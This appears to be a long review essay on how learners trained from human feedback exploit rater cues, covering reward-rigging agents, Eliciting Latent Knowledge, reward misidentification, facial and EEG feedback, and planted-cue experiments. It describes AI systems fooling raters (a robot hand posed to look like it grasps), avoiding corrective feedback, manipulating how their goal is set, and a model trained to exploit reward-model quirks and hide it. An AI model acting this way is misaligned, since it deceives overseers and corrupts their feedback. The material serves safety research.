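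Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF had failed. It produced the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck because their theory had left the return ambiguous in that setting. They also prove that where there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. It is harder to estimate those beliefs even roughly, because they vary from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters believe about the few features that affect the reward.

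### A learner that can influence its own goal

The agent in the installation example can change what the rater sees, but the reward model is finished before the policy trains on it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, consider an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. The agent can then try to influence the teacher's answers.

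Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor 1, because banking is assumed to be easier. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. A child who wants the highest score will ask the mother, even if asking her deducts 1 point under either goal, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

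Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that restrict this. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent's experience affects the learned goal only as evidence about the world:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over the possible environments μ

R is a reward function and h is the history of what the agent has done and observed. The environment fixes the probability of each goal, and the history only helps the agent find out which environment it is in. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was true before the child asked.

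The weaker condition is that the process is *unriggable*, meaning that the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. The agent then can't push the outcome in a chosen direction on average, but it may still be able to interfere. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a chess program that is assigned a side by a coin toss, with the goal of making that side win. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the program will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

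Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The converse holds in terms of expected reward if the set of possible environments is large enough. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that an unriggable process never leads the agent to accept a certain loss of reward under every goal it might learn, as the child does when it gives up reward to ask the mother. Any riggable process will lead the agent to do so under some consistent relabelling of its goals.

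The researchers tested the idea on a small grid. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father stands one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked nobody gives each career equal weight. The researchers took the mother's answer as correct, and compared the ordinary agent with one whose goal was set by what the mother would say if asked.

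| What the parents would answer | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate | Score on the correct goal | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
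| Both the same, either career equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most troubling because the agent has learned to avoid further feedback, the usual remedy for a badly taught learner. It has enough information to predict that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking. As long as nobody has answered, it can count half of the banker's reward.

The comparison agent illustrates their general fix, which defines the goal by what the teacher would have said under some fixed policy that the agent does not control. In their analogy, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told to maximise the reward that would have been written had nobody switched it on. But a designer then has to specify what counts as asking and who counts as a parent,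 and Armstrong and colleagues leave that unsolved. They also concede that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so protecting the process from the agent's influence limits people's ability to correct it later.

How far this result applies to current practice depends on what the agent optimises. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the agent knows how answers turn into goals, and that it plans ahead using whichever goal it will end up with. A policy trained against a finished reward model can't influence the ratings behind that reward model. If developers collect new ratings from a partly trained model, it could in principle influence them, but it has no incentive to do so unless training rewards it for its effect on those later ratings. The result is a warning about systems that learn from a person continuously and plan over long periods, not a prediction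 about a single round of RLHF.

### Reporting the truth and predicting what a person would believe

Even if the learner has no influence over its teachers and they never make a mistake during training, feedback can fail to separate two very different learners. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that picture correctly, the system must in some form represent the tampering, but the people watching the video can't see it.

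The natural solution is to add a component, called the reporter, that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers train the reporter on scenes that people can judge with confidence and hope that its answers stay truthful in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's inferences about the room into an answer. The *human simulator* computes what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as the answer. If the video misleads the person, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

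Ordinary feedback compares a reporter's answer with a person's. If the person answers all 1,000 training questions correctly, the person's belief always matches the truth, so the direct translator and the human simulator both get full marks. This is the tie from the two-input example, where the cue and the intended signal both matched y every time. If the person gets ten questions wrong, the human simulator still gets 1,000 marks, but the direct translator gets only 990. Least squares would then give the truth no weight, because the person's belief alone predicts every answer the feedback rewards.

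Hiding the questioner would not expose a reporter that is a human simulator. Hans had to see his questioner, but this reporter has learned to predict the questioner's answers from the video alone. The test has to use questions that an ordinary rater would get wrong and to which the examiner knows the true answer.

Christiano and colleagues consider training on such questions. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others and then label the result herself, since she knows what she did. That would catch a reporter that imitates a casual observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks every trick a person could invent. The second reporter would still miss tampering based on physics that no person understands.

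They also look for ways to favour the direct translator on grounds other than its answers. Favouring the simpler model could help while the predictor is small, because the human simulator has to contain a model of a whole person and the direct translator only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor. But a larger predictor may represent the world in less familiar terms, which makes translation more complicated, while the model of the person stays the same size, so the human simulator eventually becomes simpler. Limiting computing time runs into a similar difficulty, though they thought well-chosen training questions might still make it work.

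"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects any proposal for which it can describe one plausible failure. That suits people who want a guarantee, but it gives no estimate of how often training would produce a human simulator, and the report says it isn't obvious which reporter training would find.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into two theorems. It defines an agent as robustly capable if it chooses the best policy for its objective under every change in its circumstances, and as honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable. The first theorem is that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern an agent can learn, every agent that is robustly capable at earning that evaluator's approval simulates the evaluator and is dishonest. Random mistakes would not have this effect, because no agent could predict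 them.

The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method has no bias among the agents that are robustly capable in the training situations, it may produce the simulator, so even perfect feedback in training can't guarantee an honest agent.

The second theorem assumes that training is indifferent between policies that score equally well. Real training methods are more likely to produce some of these policies than others, and if they happen to favour honest ones, the theorem does not apply. Nobody has shown that they do. The first theorem is harder to escape in principle, but it describes a perfect optimiser. A weaker learner might never learn to model its rater when doing so gains only ten marks in a thousand. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables,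 which sets aside the problem of unfamiliar concepts that defeated the appeal to simplicity. Without that assumption, honesty would probably be harder to obtain.

Both arguments also require the model to have information that its raters lack. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that this is realistic, including findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct. It proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, stating the quality each time, and then asking for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. The model can extend the pattern it learned from these evaluators, but the training data includes no ideal evaluator, so the feedback still fits more than one way of extending it.

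In a more direct attempt, *Split Personality Training* (2026) trained a second, "honest" persona to comment on a model's behaviour, and tested it on a model that the AI company Anthropic had trained to exploit invented quirks of a reward model and to conceal this. The persona detected the exploitation with 96% accuracy. An outside observer would not have recognised the quirks, so the persona probably used information inside the model. But another model had written the persona's training examples, and the researchers accept that the persona must have relied partly on shortcuts in them.

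## Experiments with robots and simulated agents taught by people

The teacher in the last section's models was a formula, but the experiments in this section used real people. Most of them date from between 2008 and 2020 and involved simple agents, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems could do. Their findings about human teachers are more likely to still hold.

### An agent built to copy the horse

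In the University of Alberta master's thesis *Beyond Clever Hans*, Veeraiah (2017) treated the horse's skill at reading people's reactions as worth copying. People already react to machines with their faces, and a machine that could learn from those reactions would need fewer explicit corrections. Designers of earlier systems decided in advance what a smile or a nod meant, but Veeraiah wanted the machine to learn this for each user.

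He tested the idea on a task inspired by artificial arms. A simulated gripper starts at a station where it can switch between several grips. It has to pick the grip that the user considers right for the object on the screen, then move ten steps forward and grasp the object. If the user presses a button, the agent gets a reward of −1 and has to return to the station. There is no other reward. A perfect run takes 11 steps and no presses.

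A webcam films the user, and software tracks 23 points on the face. From these the agent learns a value function, an estimate Q of the total reward still to come, given the current expression and the action it is considering. In simplified form, it corrects the estimate after every step by a fraction of this error:

δ = R + Q(next expression, next action) − Q(current expression, current action)

R is the reward the agent has just received. Suppose that all estimates start at 0 and the fraction is 0.1. The gripper moves forward with the wrong grip, the user frowns, the gripper takes one more step, and the user presses the button. Then δ is −1, and the estimate for moving forward during a frown falls to −0.1. After enough repetitions, the agent turns back when it detects a frown, before the user reaches for the button. Because the formula includes the next estimate, an expression that usually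 comes just before the frown also gets a negative value.

*Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016), an earlier paper by the same student, whose name is spelled Veeraiah in the thesis, and his supervisors, tested one well-trained user. In the hardest version, where every object was new, the user pressed the button an average of 137 times over 15 objects for the agent that saw his face and 624 times for an agent that saw the object and the grip instead. With only two grips to choose from, the agent that didn't see his face did better. For the thesis, Veeraiah tested a redesigned agent with one experienced user and five newcomers. It again finished faster than the comparison agent, with p-values of 0.005 and 0.02.

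The agent that received the user's facial expression could easily win the comparison when every object was new, because the other agent identified each object by an arbitrary label and could not apply what it had learned about one object to the next. The agent that received the expression had no information about the object or even its own grip. Like Hans, it could only react to the person, so it kept changing grips until the user's expression meant "go ahead".

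Veeraiah argues that his agent goes further than Hans, because the horse learned only when to stop, while the agent learns to predict how satisfied the user is. The distinction is real, since an agent that could predict satisfaction could choose between two acceptable grips, or slow down when the user looked doubtful, even in tasks where there is nothing to stop.

The experiments do not test this distinction, however. At the station, the agent either changes its grip or moves forward, and a prediction of satisfaction is no more useful for that choice than a signal to stop. In the redesigned agent, the component that chooses actions receives only the predicted value, and Veeraiah says that it in effect picks one action when the value is below a threshold and other actions when it is above. He also reports that the agent transferred what it had learned to new tasks, but only the objects were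 new, so the old stopping rule still works. A proper test would use the learned predictions in a task with different actions, which he proposes but does not report.

The cue was also probably intentional, because Veeriah and colleagues had asked their user to be as expressive as possible and to use simple, repeatable expressions, even though the thesis is subtitled "Learning From People Without Their Really Trying".

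Reading the user need not be a fault in an artificial arm, because the right grip is whichever one the user wants, and the user is always there. It becomes cheating when the task has a right answer that doesn't depend on the user, as arithmetic does.

### Faces in place of keypresses

Veeraiah's agent used the face as its input. In a study published in 2020, researchers at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam looked at whether a face could replace the reward. They had 561 visitors, aged 6 to 72, train an agent to play a version of Super Mario for up to 15 minutes. The agent used TAMER, the early system that fits a model to people's scores, and the visitors praised or punished it by pressing keys. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train the agent, but only the keypresses did. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard that ranked them against family members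 or friends training agents in the same room.

After excluding some participants, the researchers had data from 498. Visitors told to use their faces moved them more, especially around the mouth, but pressed the keys about as often as the others. The leaderboard also increased facial movement, even without the instruction. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict, from two seconds of video around each keypress, whether the key was praise or punishment. Its accuracy ranged from 62% to 79% across the groups, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy was highest for visitors who had both the instruction and the leaderboard, and lowest for those who had neither.

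Faces were easiest to read when people were performing, and 62% is probably closer to what this network could do with natural reactions. A current vision model might do considerably better.

The researchers also replayed the recorded sessions to the agent, replacing the sign of each keypress with the one the network predicted. In the group where the network was 79% accurate, the agent scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 when it received the true signs. In the other groups it did only a little better than with random feedback. The keypresses still determined when a reward arrived, and the face supplied only its sign, so the researchers' conclusion that an agent can learn from faces alone overstates the result.

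It is also unclear what the network detected. No visitor appeared in both its training data and its test data, so it could not have memorised anyone's habits. But cheerful people may both smile more and praise more, so a network could beat chance by recognising cheerful people, without detecting any reaction to Mario. Some visitors had also been told to match their expression to the key they were pressing, so their faces partly repeated the keypress. Others might have smiled because they had just overtaken a sibling on the leaderboard. The researchers acknowledge that people might smile for reasons unrelated to the agent, and they chose not to test learning from live faces for that reason.

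### People who were not asked to teach

The experiment in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the situation of Hans's questioners, because its 17 observers, mostly computer science students, did not know that their reactions were meant to train an agent. The researchers told them only that they were recording their reactions for research. The observers watched a simulated taxi and received money according to what it earned. The taxi gained 6 dollars for picking up a passenger and lost 1 dollar for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. It switched at random between pursuing passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, which gave the observers plenty to react to.

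Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched an observer's face next to a version of the game with disguised objects, and tried to rank the three kinds of object by value. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings, is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guessing. The six averaged 0.21, and only one of them, who scored 0.57, clearly beat chance.

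A neural network trained on the recordings also ranked the objects better than chance. The researchers then tested it live with ten new observers. The taxi used the network's predictions to update its estimates of which objects were valuable and to plan its route. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a taxi driving at random, which is a weak baseline. In a separate test, 14 of the original observers watched a robot arm sort rubbish. A ranking of the arm's eight movement sequences based on the observers' facial expressions agreed fairly well with the true ranking (τ = 0.70).

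This taxi learns the value of the objects, so it can keep picking up passengers after the observer has left the room, whereas Veeraiah's gripper could not choose a grip without a face in view. But if the network misreads the observer, the taxi will keep pursuing the wrong objects after the observer leaves.

Cui and colleagues designed the experiment to rule out some irrelevant causes of a reaction. The observers sat alone in an isolated room with nothing else to watch. Some alternatives remain:

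- **Anticipation.** Reactions began between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. A wince as the taxi heads for a parked car reveals what the observer wants before anything has happened. The version of the network that worked best took its video from the event onwards, which excludes most anticipation of that event but not of the next one.
- **Luck.** The observers' pay depended on results, so a passenger picked up after a random change of plan was as welcome as one the taxi had been pursuing all along. Their faces may reveal how things turned out without revealing whether the decision was a good one.
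- **Habit.** For the ranking test, the network had trained on other sessions with the same people and could have learned their mannerisms. The ten new observers are better evidence on this point.

Smiling was one of the most common reactions, but it was not strongly associated with good or bad events. Several earlier systems had treated every smile as praise.

Recent work has mostly tried to detect a robot's errors from people's reactions. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) reports that people reacted to about 98% of the robot errors in its recordings and volunteered information about what had gone wrong for 58% of them. But how reliably a reaction indicates an error also depends on how often people react to correct actions. Suppose that 5% of a robot's actions are errors, and that people react to 98% of those and to 20% of its correct actions. In 1,000 actions, people would react to 49 errors and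 190 correct actions, so only about one reaction in five would indicate an error.

People's reactions also change with experience. When a robot made several errors in a row, some participants in *Signal or 'Noise'* began to jeer at it or speculate about its next mistake. A robot could easily interpret a joke about a future error as a response to its current action. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) warns that the signals may shift as users understand a robot better. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) found that models could detect repeated errors across different interactions with the same person, but did not test the models on new people, so the models may have learned individual participants' habits.

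Other researchers take feedback from the brain instead of the face. When a person perceives an error, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) proposes using this response as a reward because it is involuntary, which also makes it the closest modern equivalent of von Osten's head jerk. It shares the head jerk's weakness, because it depends on what the person believes to be an error. Many earlier systems also needed calibration for each user.

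### How people give reward

People do not use reward as a standard learning algorithm assumes, even when they teach on purpose with a button made for it. In *Teachable Robots* (2008), Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had untrained people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The trainers gave more praise than punishment, perhaps to encourage the robot, and changed their approach as they formed an idea of how it learned. They also used reward to suggest what the robot should do next, for example by rewarding an object it had not yet picked up.

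When a trainer gives a reward to encourage the next action, an algorithm that credits only past actions assigns the reward to the wrong ones. TAMER, for example, divides the credit for each keypress among the actions that came shortly before it, to allow for people's reaction time. If the trainer was encouraging the robot to pick up the flour, the credit goes to whatever the robot had just done. When Thomaz and Breazeal gave trainers a separate way to offer guidance, the robot learned faster.

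People also give the most feedback early in training. In the museum, feedback rose at first and then dropped sharply, as earlier TAMER studies had found. If an agent has learned to expect a reward of 1 for a good action and the trainer stops responding because the agent is doing well, the agent receives 0, the error δ is −1, and the agent starts to unlearn the action. TAMER avoids this by relying on its model of the trainer's rewards when the trainer is silent, but then the trainer has to start again when the task changes.

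Bradley Knox, who developed TAMER with Peter Stone, and colleagues tried to get more feedback from trainers by programming an agent to behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback dropped off. The trainers responded with more feedback, but the agents ended up performing worse. The researchers built in the bad behaviour. An agent that valued attention for its own sake could learn to do the same, though this experiment doesn't show that one would.

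Mark Ho and colleagues explained much of this pattern in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). A reward can work as a treat that the learner wants more of, or as a message about what the teacher has in mind, and the two can require different teaching. Suppose someone is teaching a virtual dog to follow a garden path to a door. She gives −1 when it steps onto the flowers and +2 when it steps back onto the path. Her message is clear, but a dog that only tries to collect reward gains 1 point every time it steps off the path and back on, so it will never go through the door. Across several experiments, Ho and colleagues found that people strongly tended to use rewards and punishments as messages, even when this let a learner gain points by repeating a mistake and correcting it.

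Knox and Stone had found the same problem in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. Because trainers gave mostly positive rewards, an agent that gave a lot of weight to future rewards could collect more by circling than by reaching the goal. The original TAMER avoids this by considering only the immediate reward, but then the agent does not plan ahead.

An agent can exploit these habits, even though they have nothing to do with the task. They can also be useful, because an agent that models how people teach could learn more from each reward than one that takes rewards literally.

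### When the teacher misunderstands the task

A teacher's sincere, careful feedback can also be wrong because she is mistaken about how the world works. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomised trial with 211 people, nearly all from Arizona State University, to test whether such mistaken beliefs change feedback. Their study, *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, appeared at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI.

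The participants helped plan routes for an elf who wanted a cookie on the far side of a map full of holes. The researchers told half of them that the ground was stable and the edges of the holes were safe, and the other half that the tiles were slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal was the same for everybody. Nobody saw the elf walk a route, so the participants could not find out which description was true.

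Each participant gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to plan again. The researchers measured how closely the resulting routes matched the best ones for slippery ground and for stable ground. They had calculated the best routes using a penalty of 1 per step, a penalty of 100 for falling into a hole, and a one in three chance of slipping at an edge. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, each step along an edge has an expected penalty of about 33 on slippery ground, which would justify a long detour, while on stable ground a detour wastes steps.

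People who had read that the ground was slippery steered the elf towards the longer, safer routes. The researchers also asked participants how likely they thought the elf was to slip, to estimate how much of the change in steering came from this belief. Half the participants saw maps with grass and half saw maps with ice, and the researchers analysed the two groups separately. The figures are in standard deviations.

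| Effect of reading "slippery" instead of "stable" | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the perceived risk of slipping | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Change in feedback by way of perceived risk | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Remaining change in feedback | 0.48 | 0.66 |

In both groups, feedback therefore shifted by a total of about one standard deviation, which is large. The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections would probably not solve the problem.

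The split between the second and third rows is less certain than the total because the researchers randomized the descriptions but not the perceived risk. Something else, such as how attentively people read, could have affected both the risk ratings and the routes. The remaining change may include simple obedience. One description began with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL", so participants could easily have guessed what the researchers expected, as Orne's volunteers did. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground without telling anyone which route to choose.

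Shaheen and colleagues also did not train an agent on the feedback, but such an agent would probably learn the wrong goal. If the ground is stable and the learner assumes that its teacher knows this, it has to explain the detours some other way, and it may conclude that people prefer long routes. An agent with that goal would take detours everywhere, even on maps without holes. Watching the agent succeed might correct the teacher's belief, but a nervous teacher may never let it near an edge. Shaheen and colleagues cite related work by Dandekar and colleagues (2025), who found that people's preferences also depend on what they believe the agent can do.

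### The hand in front of the camera

The picture on the screen can also mislead the teacher. The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp its object comes from the work that established pairwise comparisons as a way to train agents, which Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017 as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People compared clips of one or two seconds, and about 900 of these comparisons were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. In the car-racing game Enduro, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the game's own score, because the raters, unlike the score, rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

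The announcement that OpenAI published with the paper includes an animation of the hand and a few sentences of explanation. OpenAI gave no figures for how often the hand behaved this way or how raters scored it, so the case is an anecdote, though anyone can watch the animation.

A policy can learn to fool raters this way without any intent to deceive. Early in training, the hand moves more or less at random. In some clips it stops on the line between the camera and the object, which looks like contact on a flat screen. Raters prefer those clips to ones where the hand is obviously off to the side. The reward model then gives that position a higher score, and the policy moves the hand there more often. Raters would like a real grasp just as much, but the hand is far less likely to achieve one by accident. Raters overestimate the hand's performance here because they can't see depth. Lang and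 colleagues later described the same kind of overestimation in theory, for raters who can't see a complete log.

OpenAI added thick white lines as depth cues and reported that they dealt with the problem. The lines were meant to change what the raters could see, so their success suggests that the limited view was the cause. Comparing several runs with and without the lines would have given stronger evidence, but OpenAI did not publish such a comparison.

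More feedback of the same kind would not have corrected the hand's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues compared collecting ratings throughout training with collecting them all at the start. When all the ratings came at the start, agents sometimes learned strange behaviour. In the video game Pong, for instance, some avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long rallies. New ratings can correct this, because anyone watching can see that the agent isn't trying to score. But raters who couldn't see the gap between the hand and the object would have approved of the hand in every new comparison.

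## Experiments that plant or alter a known cue

When researchers control the cue themselves, they get clearer evidence than OpenAI's white lines provided. They train a learner on data in which the cue accompanies the right answer, then test it on data with the cue removed, or reversed so that it accompanies the wrong answer. Removing the cue shows what the learner can do without it, while reversing it shows whether the learner follows the cue or the task when the two conflict. The best designs also train a second learner on the same data with the cue shuffled at random, to show what training achieves when the cue is useless.

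### The tag on the horse photographs

In one well-known case, nobody had planted the cue. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two programs that recognise objects in photographs, a deep neural network and an older kind called a Fisher vector classifier. Both recognised horses well in photographs they had not trained on. The researchers then calculated how much each pixel contributed to each program's score for "horse". The largest contributions came from the horse and its rider in the neural network, but from the lower left corner of the photograph in the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag in that corner naming their source. The collection held 9,963 photographs, and people rarely look through all of them.

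Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures to check that the tag mattered. Cutting it out of horse photographs greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction of "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from car to horse. Pfungst had run a similar test on Hans, deliberately moving his own head to make the horse stop at a number he had chosen.

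The classifier did not depend on the tag for every horse. When the researchers sorted its pixel maps into groups, they found that it also responded to horses with riders and to the wooden hurdles used in show jumping. Its average score over all the horse photographs would therefore have fallen only modestly without the tag. The same sorting showed that a model can pass a test for one cue and still rely on another. The neural network, which had done well on the tag test, recognised aeroplanes partly by the strips that the software had added to make each picture square, which were usually plain blue around an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the maps by eye.

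### Reward models that rank well and produce bad policies

A reward model, which learns from raters, can take the same kind of shortcut. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on simulated robot arms. One had to reach a target, another to bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and a third to scratch an itch on a person's arm.

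Tien and colleagues fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons and trained a new policy on its scores. A program, rather than people, made each comparison by choosing whichever of two pieces of behaviour had the higher reward under the task's true reward function, so the labels were perfect. The behaviour came from a well-trained policy with anything from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones.

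The reward model's inputs included everything that determined the true reward, along with measurements that had no effect on it. In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance between fingertip and target and the force applied at the joints. The irrelevant inputs were the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the coordinates of the target. In the feeding task, they included the robot's joint angles and the position of the patient's head, and in the scratching task, they included the positions of the person's shoulder, elbow and wrist.

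| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success of policy trained on the reward model | Success of policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave the failing policy a higher score than the successful one (45.0 versus 3.4 in the reaching task). The failing policies had learned behavior that the reward model scored highly, so bad luck in training them cannot explain these failures.

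The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. In the comparison data, faster movement went with slightly higher true reward, and the reward model had given speed a small positive weight. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Nearly all the behaviour in its data approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model could treat "further towards the back" as if it meant "closer to the mouth". If the mouth is at 0 and positions in front of it are positive, choosing the lower number correctly picks a spoon at 10 centimetres over one at 30. But it also picks a spoon at −20 centimetres, behind the head, over the one at 10, even though the spoon at −20 is farther from the mouth.

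#### Why the held-out comparisons missed it

Tien and colleagues drew the held-out comparisons from the same mixture of skilled and random behaviour as the training data. Such a test can reveal little, as an invented example shows. Suppose the learned score is minus the distance to the target plus 0.05 times the arm's speed, and speeds in the data differ by at most 4. Speed then changes the gap between two scores by at most 0.2, so the reward model ranks almost every pair correctly. It can make a mistake only when the distances are nearly equal. But a policy that spins the arm at a speed of 200 gains 10 points from speed, while reaching a target that is never more than 1 unit away gains at most 1.

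In the earlier two-input example, a cue took over only if it matched the right answer more often than the intended signal did. Here a tiny weight on the cue is enough, because the policy can produce the cue itself, in any amount, whereas an image classifier can't add a source tag to a photograph of a car. Held-out accuracy measures the reward model on behaviour already collected, but policy training searches for the behaviour with the highest score, which may lie outside that data.

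Removing the irrelevant measurements confirmed that they were hurting performance in the reaching task, where results improved almost steadily as more were removed. Removing them did not help the feeding robot, because its reward model had learned the wrong relationship between reward and a relevant feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. A complete list of irrelevant features would therefore not have helped a developer find this fault.

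#### More data, larger models and noisier labels

More comparisons helped some tasks more than others. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326, success in the feeding task rose from 6% to 44% and then to 60%. Success in the reaching task rose only from 4% to 5% and then to 10%, and the average true reward was far worse with the most data than with the least. Success in the scratching task never exceeded 2%. Extra data from the same source reduces chance errors but adds no examples of an arm spinning wildly.

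A simulated running robot was a partial exception. With the two larger datasets, its reward model roughly agreed with the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. Policies trained with that reward model still ran poorly, which the researchers attributed to the policy training.

Larger reward models did not reliably help either. Performance improved steadily with model size only on the feeding task, which had the most data. Tien and colleagues also measured how far reward models of two sizes were from the true reward, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. The larger model was closer on behaviour like that in the comparisons (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on behaviour from policies trained on a learned reward (0.707 against 0.598). Choosing between the two by their fit to the collected data would therefore have meant picking the one that was less accurate on the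 trained policies' behaviour.

The most surprising result is the effect of noise, since the errors were exactly the kind that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes and might be expected to average out. A simulated rater who chose according to the formula mislabelled just under 3% of the comparisons. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies did much worse, and adding more of these noisy comparisons seemed to worsen the problem.

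In another test, the researchers withheld the measurements that describe the food. The feeding robot then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without those measurements, so the task was still possible. The researchers also tried penalising policies for straying from the behaviour in the comparisons, as the KL penalty in RLHF is meant to do. Their version made performance worse, though they thought other versions might work.

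These were small networks that received lists of measurements. A language model's reward model starts with far more information about what matters, so the failure rates in the table probably don't apply to it. But it can still go wrong in this way when every label is correct.

### Cues tied to the quality of a picture

Human judgments, and a much larger learner, come into a more recent experiment. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to rate the technical quality of pictures. It earned a reward when its rating came close to the average rating that human observers had given the picture. The researchers added one of four kinds of text to the instructions:

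- a statement that the picture came from a good or a bad source
- an unverified preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50
- a neutral sentence, repeated eight times or given once
- the letter A or B, with no explanation.

For each kind of cue, they trained two models on the same pictures in the same order. For one model, the cue matched the picture's quality about 90% of the time, so highly rated pictures mostly came with a cue such as "good source" or the letter A. For the control model, they shuffled the cues. They measured success by the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the human observers', which runs from −1 to 1, like Kendall's τ in the taxi experiment. The table gives the results for the models trained with a matching cue. The last column shows how much the average rating of a picture changed when only the cue changed.

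| Cue | Correlation, cue aligned | Correlation, cue reversed | Correlation, cue removed | Change in rating of the same picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad source | 0.881 | −0.027 | 0.781 | 1.36 |
| Preliminary rating | 0.878 | −0.011 | 0.760 | 1.37 |
| Repeated sentence | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.827 | 0.59 |
| Letter A or B | 0.843 | 0.799 | 0.821 | 0.11 |

The controls scored between 0.814 and 0.825 in every condition. When the cue was aligned, the other models scored 0.026 to 0.069 higher than their controls, which would have counted as progress on a benchmark whose test pictures carried the same cue.

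Li and colleagues take the model's lead over its control when the cue is aligned and subtract its lead when the cue is reversed. A model that had only become better at judging pictures would have about the same lead in both conditions and score about 0. The difference is about 0.90 for source descriptions, 0.89 for preliminary ratings, 0.30 for the repeated sentence and 0.05 for the letters.

The near-zero correlations exaggerate how much these models resemble Hans. With the cue removed, the model trained on source descriptions still reached 0.781, compared with 0.613 before training. It had learned a good deal about pictures, but when the cue was reversed, the picture and the cue pushed its ratings in opposite directions and roughly cancelled out. This is about what the two-input example suggests. A cue that matches a yes-or-no answer 90% of the time has an r of 0.8, which leaves 1 − 0.64,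 or 36%, of the variation for the intended signal to explain, whereas Hans's cue left almost none.

Without the cue, the models trained on source descriptions and preliminary ratings scored 0.04 and 0.06 below their controls, presumably because relying on the cue had led them to learn less about pictures. The models trained on letters or repeated sentences showed no such loss.

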